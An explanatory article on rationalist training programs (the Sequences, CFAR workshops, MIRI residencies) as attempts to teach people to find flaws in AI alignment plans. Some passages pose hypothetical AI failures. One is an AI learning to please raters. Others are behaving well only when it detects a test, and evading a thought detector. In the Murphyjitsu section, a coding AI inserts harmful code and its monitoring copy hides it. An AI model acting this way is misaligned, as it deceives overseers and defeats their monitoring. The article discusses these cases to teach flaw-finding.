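# Rationalist training programs as attempts to produce AI alignment thinkers

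## The skill in question and the people who tried to teach it

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity as a whole, intend. Between 2006 and 2020, a small community around the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to train people to work on it through a long series of essays, workshops in thinking techniques, short retreats for programmers, and research residencies of two to three weeks. Among other things, its members hoped to produce people who could notice how a plan for safe AI would fail before anyone told them. Some two decades into the work, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how to train that ability.

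Alignment gets harder as AI systems become more capable. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2018), written by the organizers of one of the residencies, defines the problem as getting AI systems to reliably do what their users want even after the systems have become much more capable than the users. A user can check a weak system's work and correct it. Once the system outperforms the user at most tasks, checking becomes unreliable, and a method that seemed to work in testing may stop working when nobody can tell. Much alignment work therefore consists of thinking about failures that have not happened yet.

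### The people and their organizations

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realized that nothing guaranteed such a system would have human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, and the institute now wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment.

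The rationalist community grew up around two websites. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky published most of the Sequences, his essays on reasoning, there. He opened his own site, LessWrong, in February 2009, seeded it with those essays, and finished the series that April. Members study how human judgment goes wrong and try to get better at believing true things and reaching their goals. Many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and many think advanced AI could end the human species.

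The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began as an offshoot of MIRI in 2012. Its founders, Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch, wanted to turn these ideas into exercises people could practice in person. CFAR sold places at its own workshops to the public and also ran events with or for MIRI.

Teaching rationality was tied to recruitment from the beginning. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. This was more than three years before the first of the Sequences. In 2009 the institute described LessWrong as a key place for finding recruits, and many participants in its visiting fellows program had first heard of the institute there. The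 essays may well have taught their readers something, but they also worked as a filter, and it is hard to tell the two effects apart afterwards.

### Noticing the flaw first

Suppose a company plans to make its AI safe by having people rate its answers and training it to produce answers that get high ratings. One engineer reads the plan and asks, unprompted, what happens if the system learns to write answers that merely look good to the raters. A second engineer sees nothing wrong with the plan until the first explains the worry, then agrees at once, can restate it clearly, and perhaps works out the details better than the first did. Both engineers now hold the same opinion of the plan, though only the first found the problem.

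Problem-finding, in this sense, means noticing a serious way an alignment plan could fail before anyone has pointed it out. The failure must be serious because someone who objects to every plan will also object to the bad ones, without showing any skill. The skill is hard for teachers to test because a known failure works as a test only if the student hasn't heard of it, so a course that explains the known failures can no longer use them as exam questions.

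Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) explains why he thinks the skill matters so much. The essay lists 43 numbered points on why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a person can do, to kill everyone. Most of the points concern the technology, but the last seven are about the people working on the problem.

He starts those seven with a familiar pattern in science and engineering. A young researcher attacks a hard problem with great optimism, ignores the warnings of older colleagues, learns from failure that the problem is hard, and later warns the next young researcher. This cycle works because people survive their mistakes. If the first major mistake with a powerful AI kills everybody, nobody can learn from it, so researchers would have to acquire a veteran's suspicion of their own ideas in advance. A reader who thinks extinction unlikely can still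 accept a weaker version of the argument, that the more harm a failure would do, the more valuable it is to have someone who can foresee it.

Point 39 bears most directly on teaching. Yudkowsky writes there that he worked out the dangers without anyone arguing him into them, and that he has trouble feeling hopeful about people who waited for somebody else to supply the argument. He writes that the ability to notice lethal difficulties unprompted is "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery to me", and that he does not know how to train it into others. He guesses that it probably has to do with "security mindset", a computer security term for the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would. His other guesses are a refusal to play out scripts and an ability to work in a field that is in a state of chaos.

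In point 41 he argues that reading the list and agreeing with it cannot make someone a core alignment researcher. He considers someone a peer only if they could write such a list from scratch. He grants that some of his analysis must be wrong, and says that finding and fixing the errors would take the same ability. By his account, nobody else wrote the list during the five or so years he was busy with other things. He says he "tried really really hard" to replace himself before his health got worse, and that he failed.

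Yudkowsky had spent years on this effort, so his admission that it failed is more believable than a claim of success would have been. He also claims to be the only person who can do the work, but that claim is much shakier. The fact that nobody else had written such a list is weak evidence that nobody else could have. Yudkowsky himself raises one other explanation, that people with the knowledge may be unable to write clearly, and says he is not hopeful about it. Others may have thought the list a poor use of their time, or may have disagreed with its conclusions. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger answered the post with five difficulties that he thought it had left out.

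Yudkowsky's early career also complicates the picture of someone who just sees these things. He helped found an institute to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner, and he saw the central objection to that plan only at some point in the following three years. Flaws are hardest to find in one's own plans, and he did find this one, but a teacher watching him in the autumn of 2000 might not have picked him out as the person with the gift.

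Yudkowsky writes in point 40 that funders cannot tell good alignment work from bad without his supervision. If that were true, the only available test of problem-finding would be his approval, and a student could do well by learning to predict his opinions. That would be deference, adopting a respected person's conclusion instead of working it out, which is nearly the opposite of the skill. A fair assessment needs some other sign that a problem is real, for example that researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky take it up, or that it later turns up in an experiment.

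### Four different results

A training program in this area can produce at least four things, which people often conflate because all four can look like "more alignment researchers".

**Concern about AI risk** is the belief that advanced AI could do great harm and that somebody should work on it. A good talk can convince a participant of this in an evening.

**Understanding of known arguments.** A participant can explain why experts expect particular plans to fail. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of developers who build a detector for bad thoughts inside an AI and then train the AI until the detector finds none. The training may remove some bad thoughts, but it also rewards those the detector cannot pick up. Someone who understands this can apply it to similar proposals.

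Participants with the **ability to solve posed problems** can make progress on a question that somebody else has formulated, such as a conjecture to prove or a detector to improve. Universities are fairly good at training this ability.

**Problem-finding.** A participant notices a serious flaw that nobody had described.

Achieving one of these results does not guarantee the next. Many worried people cannot say why a given plan would fail, and some who can recite the arguments have never done research. The step from the third result to the fourth is the easiest to overlook, because skilled researchers look so impressive. In his point 40, Yudkowsky doubts that money could buy good alignment work from celebrated scientists in other fields, because many of them earned their names where results quickly show whether an idea is right, and they may not do equally well without that feedback. He gives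 no data for this conjecture. He concedes that high-powered young talents who are interested and have done the reading stand a better chance than a random person. The four results also do not form a strict sequence, since somebody could spot a fatal flaw in a plan and have no idea how to repair it.

The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. If participants report in a survey that they now take AI risk seriously, that is evidence of concern. A job at an alignment organization suggests concern and probably some research ability, and a published proof shows that its author can solve problems. None of these shows whether the person would have caught the flaw in the company's rating plan.

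### The programs

The table lists the four programs in the order they began. The last two are the residencies, called the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), and then the retreats for programmers, called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS).

| Program | Years | Length | Approximate numbers | Cost to participants | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sequences | 2006–2009; as a book, 2015 | Read at one's own pace | Open to any reader | Free online | Explain the theory and practice of rationality, and attract gifted programmers |
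| CFAR workshops | 2012–2020 | About 4.5 days | About 25 per workshop; about 1,800 people at all CFAR events of this length or longer | $3,900, with limited financial aid | Teach techniques for better thinking |
| MSFP | From 2015; fifth edition in 2019 | 16 to 20 days | 20–24 places in 2018 | Free | Improve participants' ability to do technical alignment research |
| AIRCS | 2018 to early 2020 | 4 days | About 15 per workshop; eight workshops in 2018 | Free, travel included | Provide a place to discuss AI risk and introduce some thinking tools |

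The CFAR total of 1,800 comes from Anna Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). She counted about sixty retreats of various kinds, so the total may include some people who came for AIRCS or MSFP. The price and group size match CFAR's advertisement, *September CFAR Workshop*.

Not all of the programs claimed to teach problem-finding. CFAR offered its general workshops to people with all sorts of goals, and a workshop had served its purpose if a participant went home and fixed a bad habit. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes the retreats modestly, as a gathering place with some thinking tools, though a commenter who knew them from the inside wrote under Salamon's post that they were explicitly recruitment programs for MIRI. The MSFP residency came closest to promising problem-finding. MIRI's (2019) call for that year's program listed the skill of noticing "where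 the dots don't actually connect" and promised to help participants become thinkers who can "locate a good question". If these methods could teach the skill, the results should show up at MSFP.

The programs were also closely connected. Staff from MIRI and CFAR ran both AIRCS and MSFP, and the plan for the 2018 residency included teaching the reasoning skills from the Sequences. A typical summer fellow might have read the essays at nineteen, paid for a CFAR workshop at twenty-two and arrived at the residency a year later. If that person then found an important problem, nobody could say with much confidence which program deserved the credit, or whether any did.

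### Who came, and what they would have done anyway

A hypothetical residency picks 20 people from 200 applicants, and five years later eight of the 20 work on alignment. The interviewers chose applicants who already cared about the subject and were strong in mathematics, and six of the eight would have ended up in the field without the residency. The program therefore caused only two of the eight careers. If one of those two people would have entered the field a year later anyway, the program gained only a year of work from that person.

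The six are a selection effect, meaning that the good outcome came from who was admitted and not from what they were taught. The counterfactual is what each person would have done without the program. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators have to estimate it, ideally by admitting applicants at random and comparing them with the ones left out. Failing that, they can look at people who were admitted but could not come, or ask participants to guess, which is easy but not very reliable.

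A commenter on Salamon's announcement ran into the same problem while looking for ways to measure whether rationality training works. He considered checking whether CFAR alumni reach common goals such as a well-paid job, but realized that a workshop that costs thousands of dollars attracts people who are already doing well. Alignment programs select for intelligence and prior interest more than money, and this selection is probably stronger. A free retreat with paid travel removes the financial barrier, but the organizers still choose whom to invite, and MIRI drew its AIRCS participants largely from communities whose thinking styles it already liked, including functional programmers.

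Selection is useful apart from any teaching. If a few people with the skill exist and do not know one another, a program that finds them and houses them together for two weeks may do more for alignment than any lesson. The program's success would provide very little evidence about whether the skill can be taught.

A real effect can also be unwelcome. Another commenter said that a CFAR workshop ten years earlier finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities (making AI more powerful), and that they now think this change was for the worse.

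## The Sequences: teaching through essays

Yudkowsky writes in *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his website, that he blogged daily from August 2007 to May 2009 because he suspected a daily deadline would make him write faster. The essays cover probability theory, evolution, physics and psychology experiments on errors of judgment. They depend on one another so heavily that he suggests reading them in order.

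### What Yudkowsky wanted from them

In 2011 Yudkowsky said that he had spent a few years failing to get other people involved in his AI project. He decided he had to start over and explain the basics, because people couldn't follow the advanced arguments without them. His example was scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for a small problem as for an enormous one. Someone who has never heard of it, he said, will give to a charity for kittens with rare diseases and feel that they have done as much good as they could. By his account the essays worked, and the institute began to grow faster and attract more interesting people.

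He had said much the same in the closing series of essays, "The Craft and the Community". In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), he wrote that after years of getting bogged down he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", meaning that he tried to train people who could help instead of looking for them. He expected many of them to have no interest in his project, and said that was fine. He even proposed that other causes, from atheism to marijuana legalization, share the same teaching material and accept that some of the people they trained would go elsewhere.

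That is a much looser aim than training alignment researchers. Yudkowsky had been far more selective in an earlier guide for would-be AI programmers, where he wrote that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". But the 2009 essays addressed anyone who wanted to think better. He ended them that April with *Go Forth and Create the Art!* (2009), which left readers to finish developing the art of rationality. He wrote that it still lacked, among other things, ways to overcome akrasia (failing to do what one thinks best), ways to coordinate groups, and a science of teaching and testing. In the *Preface* (2015) to the book edition, he wrote that he had meant to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems", and did not name AI as one of them.

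Yudkowsky said at the time that he hoped the essays would bring in recruits. The demand that they produce someone able to replace him is much clearer in writing from 2022, when he said in *AGI Ruin* that he had tried and failed to do so. He may well have had that goal all along, but judging the essays by it holds them to a much higher standard than he had publicly promised.

### Habits for finding problems

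Four of the habits that Yudkowsky tried to teach bear directly on problem-finding.

**Noticing confusion.** In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky describes someone in a chat room asking for medical advice on behalf of a friend. The friend had chest pains and called an ambulance, but the paramedics said it was nothing and left. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who knew that ambulance crews take practically everyone to hospital. He found an explanation anyway, though it felt a little forced. The friend turned out to have invented the story. Yudkowsky concluded that he should have taken the forced feeling as a sign that either his model or the story was false. An engineer with this habit who sees a safety test go much better than expected will want to know why before trusting the result.

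A related habit is to check whether a statement has any content. According to the LessWrong summaries of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, "democracy" and "freedom" can serve as applause lights, words that nobody disapproves of and that speakers use to dismiss difficulties. Talk of balancing risks and opportunities is an applause light if no specifics follow. A fair number of corporate statements on AI safety would fail this check.

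**Holding off on proposing solutions.** Yudkowsky took this rule from the psychologist Norman Maier, who advised groups to discuss a problem as thoroughly as they could before anyone suggested an answer. People get attached to the first answer they hear and spend the rest of the meeting defending it. Yudkowsky thought this gets worse with harder problems, and complained that most people he met took less than fifteen seconds to propose a way to give an AI good motives. People were still repeating the lesson in 2022, when a LessWrong commenter described newcomers whose first alignment idea hits a fundamental barrier and who then produce a string of patches that don't get past it. The commenter advised them to stop generating solutions and understand the problem better.

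**Seeking the strongest objection to one's own plan.** Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. An honest investigator lists the signs, weighs them, and then writes at the bottom of the page how likely it is that box A holds the diamond. A salesman hired by the owner of box A writes "box A" at the bottom first and fills in the arguments above it. Even good arguments can't make his conclusion more accurate, because he wrote it before he had them. People also do this to themselves. Yudkowsky noticed that religious believers who pride themselves on doubting often rehearse objections they can already answer comfortably. He recommended deliberately thinking about the most painful objection, which someone who has spent two years on an alignment method would probably rather not hear.

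The habit of **working on a problem that looks impossible** keeps people at a hard problem long enough to find flaws. Yudkowsky argued that researchers avoid such problems because they offer no good chance of another publication within three months and because confusion is embarrassing. In his view, a problem can look impossible because nobody has understood it yet, and the way to find out is to keep studying it. In 2011 he said that people who see a scary, confusing problem that everyone avoids, and decide to stay away too, have "their priorities exactly backward". The same advice can also keep someone on a hopeless project for a decade.

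These are sensible habits, and a researcher with all four would probably catch more mistakes than one with none. But the first requires much of what a teacher would like to produce, since a reader can resolve to act on every feeling of confusion and still not feel confused at the right moment. The second engineer in the earlier example saw nothing wrong with the plan to train an AI on people's ratings, and so had no forced feeling to notice.

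Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2017 with two dialogues on security mindset, a phrase the security expert Bruce Schneier had popularized with a story about a toy ant farm. The box contained no ants, only a card for telling the company where to mail them. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

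In the dialogues, a startup founder called Amber takes advice from a security expert called Coral, who distinguishes security mindset from ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines a thief stealing the file of users' passwords and puts it behind a stronger lock. Somebody with security mindset tries to avoid depending on the lock, so they store only a scrambled version of each password, from which it is very hard to recover the original. A stolen file then does much less damage. This design relies on fewer assumptions, so it also helps against attacks that nobody thought of.

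Yudkowsky argues that this way of thinking applies to AI alignment even though there may be no attacker. A powerful system searching for ways to reach its goal will try a huge number of options, and some of them will violate its designers' assumptions even if the system isn't hostile. The dialogues improve on the earlier essays by giving readers something to do even when nothing feels wrong, which is to list their assumptions and try to rely on fewer of them. But Yudkowsky still had no training method to offer.

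### A wish and a burning building

"The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", from November 2007, comes closest to an exercise in finding failures. Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes chosen outcomes more likely by resetting time whenever the future turns out wrong. Its owner therefore only experiences a future that didn't trigger a reset. The device doesn't understand English, so its owner has to specify what counts as a good future in terms that its sensors can measure.

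The owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The owner shows the device a photograph of her so it can pick out her body, then defines the goal as her distance from the center of the building. A reset becomes less likely the farther away she gets. The definition looks reasonable, since a rescued mother would be outside and far from the fire.

The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air and away from the building at great speed, which meets the owner's definition of an excellent result.

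The device also has a regret button. It treats any future in which the owner presses the button as very bad, which is meant to rule out outcomes the owner would hate. But as the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes them. The safeguard has still worked as specified, because the owner never pressed the button.

Yudkowsky then tries to repair the wish by having the owner add that the mother must be alive. She might still survive with terrible burns or lasting brain damage. The owner can exclude those too, but must then decide how much risk to the other people in the building is acceptable. Every repair relies on a further judgment that the owner would make without noticing. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the device shares everything the owner would use to judge the result.

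His explanation of why people miss the explosion is the most useful part. People whose neighbor begged them to get her mother out of a fire might run in or call for help, but they would never think of blowing up the building. They discard such plans before becoming aware of them, so a request feels much safer than it is. To find the failure, the reader has to consider the options they normally discard.

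A reader could practise this by stopping after the goal is defined and writing down five ways it could go wrong before reading on. But nothing in the essay makes them stop, and the gas main blows up a few lines later. Most readers probably watch Yudkowsky find the flaw, agree that it was obvious, and come away with a vivid argument against simple goals. They then understand a known argument, which is the second of the four results a program can produce.

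Readers should next be able to recognize the same pattern elsewhere. Somebody who has understood the Outcome Pump ought to look at the plan to train an AI on ratings and ask which answers would earn high ratings without being good. This would be a limited form of transfer, the use of a skill on a different kind of problem from the one on which a person learned it. Transfer would go further if the reader could spot a flaw unrelated to a badly stated goal, such as an AI that behaves well in tests because it can tell that they are tests. A reader who learned from examples about wishes might keep finding badly stated goals and miss this flaw.

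Yudkowsky has described the same difficulty in his own education. He learned to distrust hopeful stories about powerful processes partly by reading about a dispute in evolutionary biology. Some biologists had expected natural selection to produce pleasant results, until George Williams argued in the 1960s that selection doesn't work that way. Yudkowsky applied the lesson to AI and retold the episode in the Sequences. In 2023 he admitted that someone else could read the same history and draw the wrong lesson from it. He could tell them the right one, but that wouldn't give them whatever had enabled him to reach it.

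### "Even a single Eliezer-substitute"

The harshest verdict on the essays as a source of alignment researchers came almost in passing, in a comment on a 2022 post by Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders. Critch had written that people who worried about AI early were ridiculed and, he thought, became too distrustful of the outside world. The commenter, lc, complained that the community had put nearly all its money and labor into research and hardly any into raising the alarm. lc called the Sequences fantastic but thought them a poor way to spread an idea, because they took roughly 1,700 pages to convey a core of perhaps ten. The commenter also wondered what the world might look like if ten full Yudkowskys and fifty partial ones had campaigned for fifteen years.

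Another commenter replied that this would obviously have been amazing, and asked which people lc had in mind. The commenter doubted that the community had got "even a single Eliezer-substitute", although producing one had been a key goal of writing the Sequences.

*AGI Ruin* shows that Yudkowsky agrees with this verdict, but the verdict is less damning than it sounds. The commenter was asking for people who could write something as relevant and compelling as the Sequences, and a person could be superb at finding flaws in alignment plans without being able to do that. It's also an odd standard for a course of study, since a physics textbook can teach its readers physics even if none of them becomes its author's equal. A reader might have gone from finding no flaws to finding one a year, which would be valuable, but someone looking only for a second Yudkowsky would miss it.

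In September 2021, Yudkowsky gave a rough assessment of the whole field in a chat with invited guests, published in edited form as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). He said that almost everybody was "bouncing off the real hard problems at the center", with a few exceptions. He thought Paul Christiano was trying to have foundational ideas, though all of them were wrong, and that ten more people like him might help. He thought Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get there too late. He also credited Stuart Armstrong's work on getting an AI to accept being shut down, and an idea Jessica Taylor had while at MIRI. The list is short for a field then well over a decade old. But it is weak evidence about the essays' effect either way, because it reflects Yudkowsky's own taste and he didn't say whether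 these people had learned anything from them.

Other people credit the essays with a great deal. Nate Soares, then a programmer at Google, read the Sequences before he turned to MIRI's research, and he later ran the institute. Another person, now in AI safety research, has written that they read an essay by Yudkowsky at 21, went through a long period of dread, and came out of it at 24 with work they find deeply rewarding, though the essay may not have been one of the Sequences. In *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences*, a LessWrong user guesses that the Sequences account for several percent of everything the rationality community has achieved, but this guess doesn't separate teaching from recruitment. The personal stories are better evidence that essays can change what someone works on, though they don't show whether the person became better at finding problems.

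Some readers already knew much of what the essays taught. One participant in LessWrong's *Rationality Reading Group* enjoyed the opening part of the book but didn't expect it to change their life, because they already understood the ideas intuitively and applied them pretty well. They did think they could now explain them better. The one bias they hadn't been good at catching was availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. If this reader had gone on to do good alignment work, the Sequences would have looked like excellent training, even though the reader had much of the skill beforehand.

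### Theory without practice

In the *Preface*, Yudkowsky lists five large mistakes he made. The largest was that he concentrated on theory and didn't see that the hard part for a learner is finding a way to practise. The second was choosing impressive, abstract examples, which are hard to practise on because they are so far from the reader's life. He still thought the essays had helped a surprising number of people, but wrote that they "didn't work reliably". A newcomer who agreed with the *Preface* asked in the comments, "How does one get in the reps?"

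Readers of an essay also get very little correction. Someone who misunderstands the Outcome Pump can go for years without finding out. Other readers, and sometimes Yudkowsky, might dispute a comment, which is more than most books offer, but this helped only those who wrote their mistakes down in public. Yudkowsky saw the danger at the time. In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, he wrote, "I can say these words but not the rule that generates them", and warned that attempts to learn such things tend to turn into passwords, phrases that students repeat without understanding. In alignment, a student who can say "the AI might just learn to please the raters" may have understood a problem or may have learned what people at MIRI like to hear.

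His readers also had doubts. One replied to that essay that he was expecting too much of an audience made up mostly of programmers looking for something to read when they should be working. The reader feared that LessWrong would become entertainment for daydreamers, and suggested that people pick a personal failing, set a short deadline for fixing it, and report the result whether or not the attempt worked. Another reader said that people should announce their attempts beforehand, as medical researchers register trials, because otherwise they would mainly report successes.

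This was a small version of the problem Yudkowsky considered most serious. LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* records that in his first essay of 2006 he compared rationality to a martial art and observed that skill in it is harder to verify. In *A Sense That More Is Possible* (2009), he called the problem of telling successful training from failure "the essential, blocking obstacle". A fighting school quickly finds out whether its students can hit anyone, but a school of rationality can go on for years on charisma and good stories. He complained that psychologists typically had students practise for an hour and tested them two weeks later. He wanted a three-month summer program in two versions, with half of the students in each and a survey after five years. He didn't claim to have mastered the art himself. He said he had put tremendous effort into a single part of it, untangling confused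 questions, and had no room in his life for another.

*Three Levels of Rationality Verification* (2009) is his attempt to work out what a test would need to do, and it sets three levels of difficulty:

- A **reputational** test keeps teachers honest by putting them through a realistic trial, as when the masters of rival fighting schools meet in a duel. It doesn't reveal which part of the training made the difference.
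- An **experimental** test has to work on a hundred students of one method and a hundred of another, so that somebody can compare the averages. It can be quite noisy. Asking people how happy they are on a scale of 1 to 10 is crude, but it works well enough over a large group.
- An **organizational** test has to be good enough to decide whom to hire or promote. It needs to be accurate for each individual and hard to cheat on, and the happiness question fails at once, because anyone who wants the job will answer 10.

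Alignment programs need the organizational kind of test to pick out the few people with the skill, and the experimental kind to learn whether their teaching works. The experimental kind looks feasible. A program could recruit two hundred people, give half of them the essays, show everyone a set of alignment plans with serious flaws that nobody has published, and count how many flaws each group finds. The hard part is obtaining the flaws, since somebody has to discover them first and keep them secret. Yudkowsky anticipated something like this when he begged his readers for ideas and offered to take by email any test that would work better in secret, though he considered secrecy a major disadvantage. The problem was still open twelve years later. *Rationality Verification*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Yudkowsky and Ravid last updated in 2021, calls it possibly the single largest problem for anyone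 who wants to train people systematically.

*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* argues that Yudkowsky's list of mistakes didn't go deep enough. It says the Sequences were not only impractical but also left too little room for empirical work, in which a person builds a model of a subject and tests it against the world. Yudkowsky could reply that nobody can learn by experiment from a disaster that kills everyone. That is a fair answer about superhuman AI, but it doesn't excuse the teaching, which could be tested safely by checking whether a hundred readers of the Sequences find more flaws than a hundred other people.

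In the preface, Yudkowsky called the lack of practice a "huge mistake of mine" and wrote that CFAR was now working on repairing it "in a more systematic fashion".

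## CFAR workshops: teaching thinking techniques

CFAR tried to give people the practice they didn't get from reading the essays. It took about 25 participants away for four and a half days at a time, and around a dozen staff and volunteers ran each workshop, roughly one for every two participants. Participants soon had to try each technique on a problem from their own lives, often with a partner.

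Anna Salamon, who was often in charge, describes the format in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025). Participants made a "bugs list" of things they wanted to fix, took small classes, and spent much of the remaining time applying what they had learned. To help them make friends, staff handed out flashcards of names and faces. Salamon counts roughly 1,900 participants at programs of this length or longer, slightly more than her other figure of 1,800. At $3,900 each, 25 participants would have brought in nearly $100,000. CFAR also needed donations, and by her account a large majority came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way.

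The exercises came from the Sequences but covered only part of them. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question-and-answer session, Salamon wrote that the workshops did not teach most of the skills in the essays, and that teaching them would have taken more than four days. Staff gave guests a printed copy of one part of the Sequences and encouraged them to read more.

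### The techniques

In 2016, Duncan Sabien, then on CFAR's staff, wrote the workshops' reference book, the *CFAR Handbook*, working from handouts. The book has been public since 2020 and presents most of the techniques as short procedures that a person can start on purpose.

The inner simulator is CFAR's name for the intuitive sense of how things work that people build up from experience. It lets someone catch a falling pen without calculating anything. In the chapter *Murphyjitsu*, Sabien suggests imagining concrete scenes and noticing the intuitive reaction. Someone who pictures a laptop balanced on the edge of a table in a busy office will probably see it fall. They can also imagine 70 guests arriving at a party with food for 25 and rate their surprise from one to ten. This goes further than the Sequences' advice on noticing confusion because it lets workshop participants deliberately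 look for the feeling instead of waiting for it to arise.

A trigger-action plan ties an intention to a specific event. Sabien's example is someone who means to spend half an hour on a school's website but gets home tired and forgets. They pick something that happens every evening, such as the squeak of their bedroom chair, and decide to open the website when they hear it. The plan works best when the trigger is hard to miss and the action is small enough to do immediately. Rehearsing the pair mentally makes it easier to remember.

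Goal factoring starts with something a person already does. They write down every purpose it serves, look for an easier way to achieve each one, and ask whether they'd be happy with the replacements. Someone who dislikes their evening class may find that they go for the company, and that a weekly dinner would do as well. If they would still miss the class, they have probably left a purpose off the list. The owner of the Outcome Pump needed this kind of check, since each of their wishes left out something they cared about.

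In double crux, two people who disagree look for a belief that could change either of their minds. Suppose one friend wants to ban cars from the town center and another opposes the ban. If the first would drop the idea if shops lost customers, and the second would accept it if they didn't, the friends can look up what happened to shops in other towns. The method works well for assumptions that at least one of them doubts, but if both take something for granted, neither is likely to offer it as a crux.

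Hamming questions are named after Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who asked colleagues what the most important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. CFAR had workshop participants ask themselves the same questions about their own lives.

The five-minute timer, which the handbook calls a resolve cycle, is the simplest technique. A participant picks a problem, starts the timer, and tries to solve it before the time is up. Five minutes was a considerable improvement on the fifteen seconds Yudkowsky had complained about. A teacher with a timer can also make students look for the flaw before anyone shows it to them, which an essay can't do.

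### The same pre-mortem on two plans

Murphyjitsu is CFAR's version of the pre-mortem, an exercise by the decision researcher Gary Klein in which a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. Asking what could go wrong doesn't work very well. Sabien cites an experiment in which 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. Their average guess was 48.6 days, but they took 55.5. In another experiment, people who imagined that an outcome had already happened thought of more plausible ways for it to come about.

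The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a goal and write a plan with steps concrete enough to picture.
2. Imagine a message from the future saying that the plan failed, and notice how surprising this is.
3. If it isn't shocking, come up with the most believable story of what went wrong.
4. Change the plan to prevent that.
5. Repeat from step 2 until failure would be a real shock.

In an invented example, a woman wants to practise the piano on Tuesday and Thursday evenings. She imagines that three months have passed and she has hardly played. This doesn't surprise her, because the keyboard was in a cupboard and she came home hungry and sat down with her phone. She decides to leave the keyboard set up in the kitchen and play for ten minutes before dinner. She imagines failing again, this time because she worried about disturbing the neighbors, so she buys headphones. Now failure would shock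 her, so she stops planning and begins. Two weeks later she has played only once, because her daughter does homework in the kitchen at that hour. She hadn't foreseen this, but she has lost only two weeks and will think of it next time.

The second example, also invented, concerns an alignment plan. A company wants an AI to write its software but fears the AI might secretly insert harmful code. One of its engineers proposes that a second AI read every change and raise an alarm if anything looks like sabotage. She imagines that a year has passed and harmful code got through. This doesn't surprise her, because the second AI was an older model that couldn't follow clever code. She replaces it with a copy of the model that writes the software. In the next round, she imagines that staff get forty false alarms a day and have stopped reading them. She sets a limit on false alarms and asks colleagues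 to plant some harmful code as a test, and the copy catches all of it. A third failure would shock her, so by the rules of the exercise she has finished.

However, a copy may share the original's faults. Whatever leads the first model to insert harmful code may also lead the second to let it through, even if the second still reports the code her colleagues planted. The engineer foresaw a weak tool and people ignoring alarms because both problems are common in offices. She has never seen one program hide another's harmful code, so her inner simulator has no experience to draw on, but it still gives her a confident answer. Sabien warns about this in the handbook with the example of drivers skidding on ice for the first time. Many brake hard because they have learned that braking stops a car.

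Unlike the pianist, she won't learn from events that she was wrong. The log shows no alarms at the end of the year, but it would show none whether the code was clean or the copy had concealed harmful code. She could get some evidence by training a model to insert harmful code and checking whether its copy reports it, but she would think of that test only if she already suspected the flaw.

Murphyjitsu can still help with alignment. An engineer with a faint worry about the copy might use step 3 to turn it into a definite objection, when they might otherwise have let it go. But the stopping rule is a problem because it treats shock at the idea of failure as a sign that the plan is good, and a person who can't see the flaw will also be shocked.

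### How staff chose what to teach

Salamon has said that she and some colleagues began by interviewing people they admired, trying to work out how those people thought, and writing it down as steps for others to follow. She has since rejected this approach. CFAR's *Mission* (2022) also credits research in cognitive science and lessons from more than a thousand alumni. Instructors lived alongside the guests during a workshop, so they could try an explanation on someone, see why it hadn't worked, and try another. Sabien describes Murphyjitsu as the product of this sort of trial and criticism, with strong anecdotal support but no formal research on the whole technique.

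In the early years, CFAR staff relied heavily on participants' satisfaction to judge the workshops. The first workshops worked only for people who had read the Sequences. By the end of 2013, CFAR reported that smart newcomers, including a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher, were mostly happy with the workshop and thought it valuable. Satisfied participants help sell places at $3,900, but judging workshops by satisfaction favors classes that help participants soon. Salamon noted in 2019 that goal factoring and Murphyjitsu benefit the individual. The habit of setting out one's reasoning so that others can check and build on it mostly benefits the group, over a longer time, and she found it harder to teach to people who came for their own benefit.

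She also thought this habit mattered less in a young field like AI safety, where progress often depends on hunches that nobody can yet put into words. The habit may matter less for finding a flaw, but an engineer with only a hunch that the copy is a bad idea will have trouble persuading her company to drop it.

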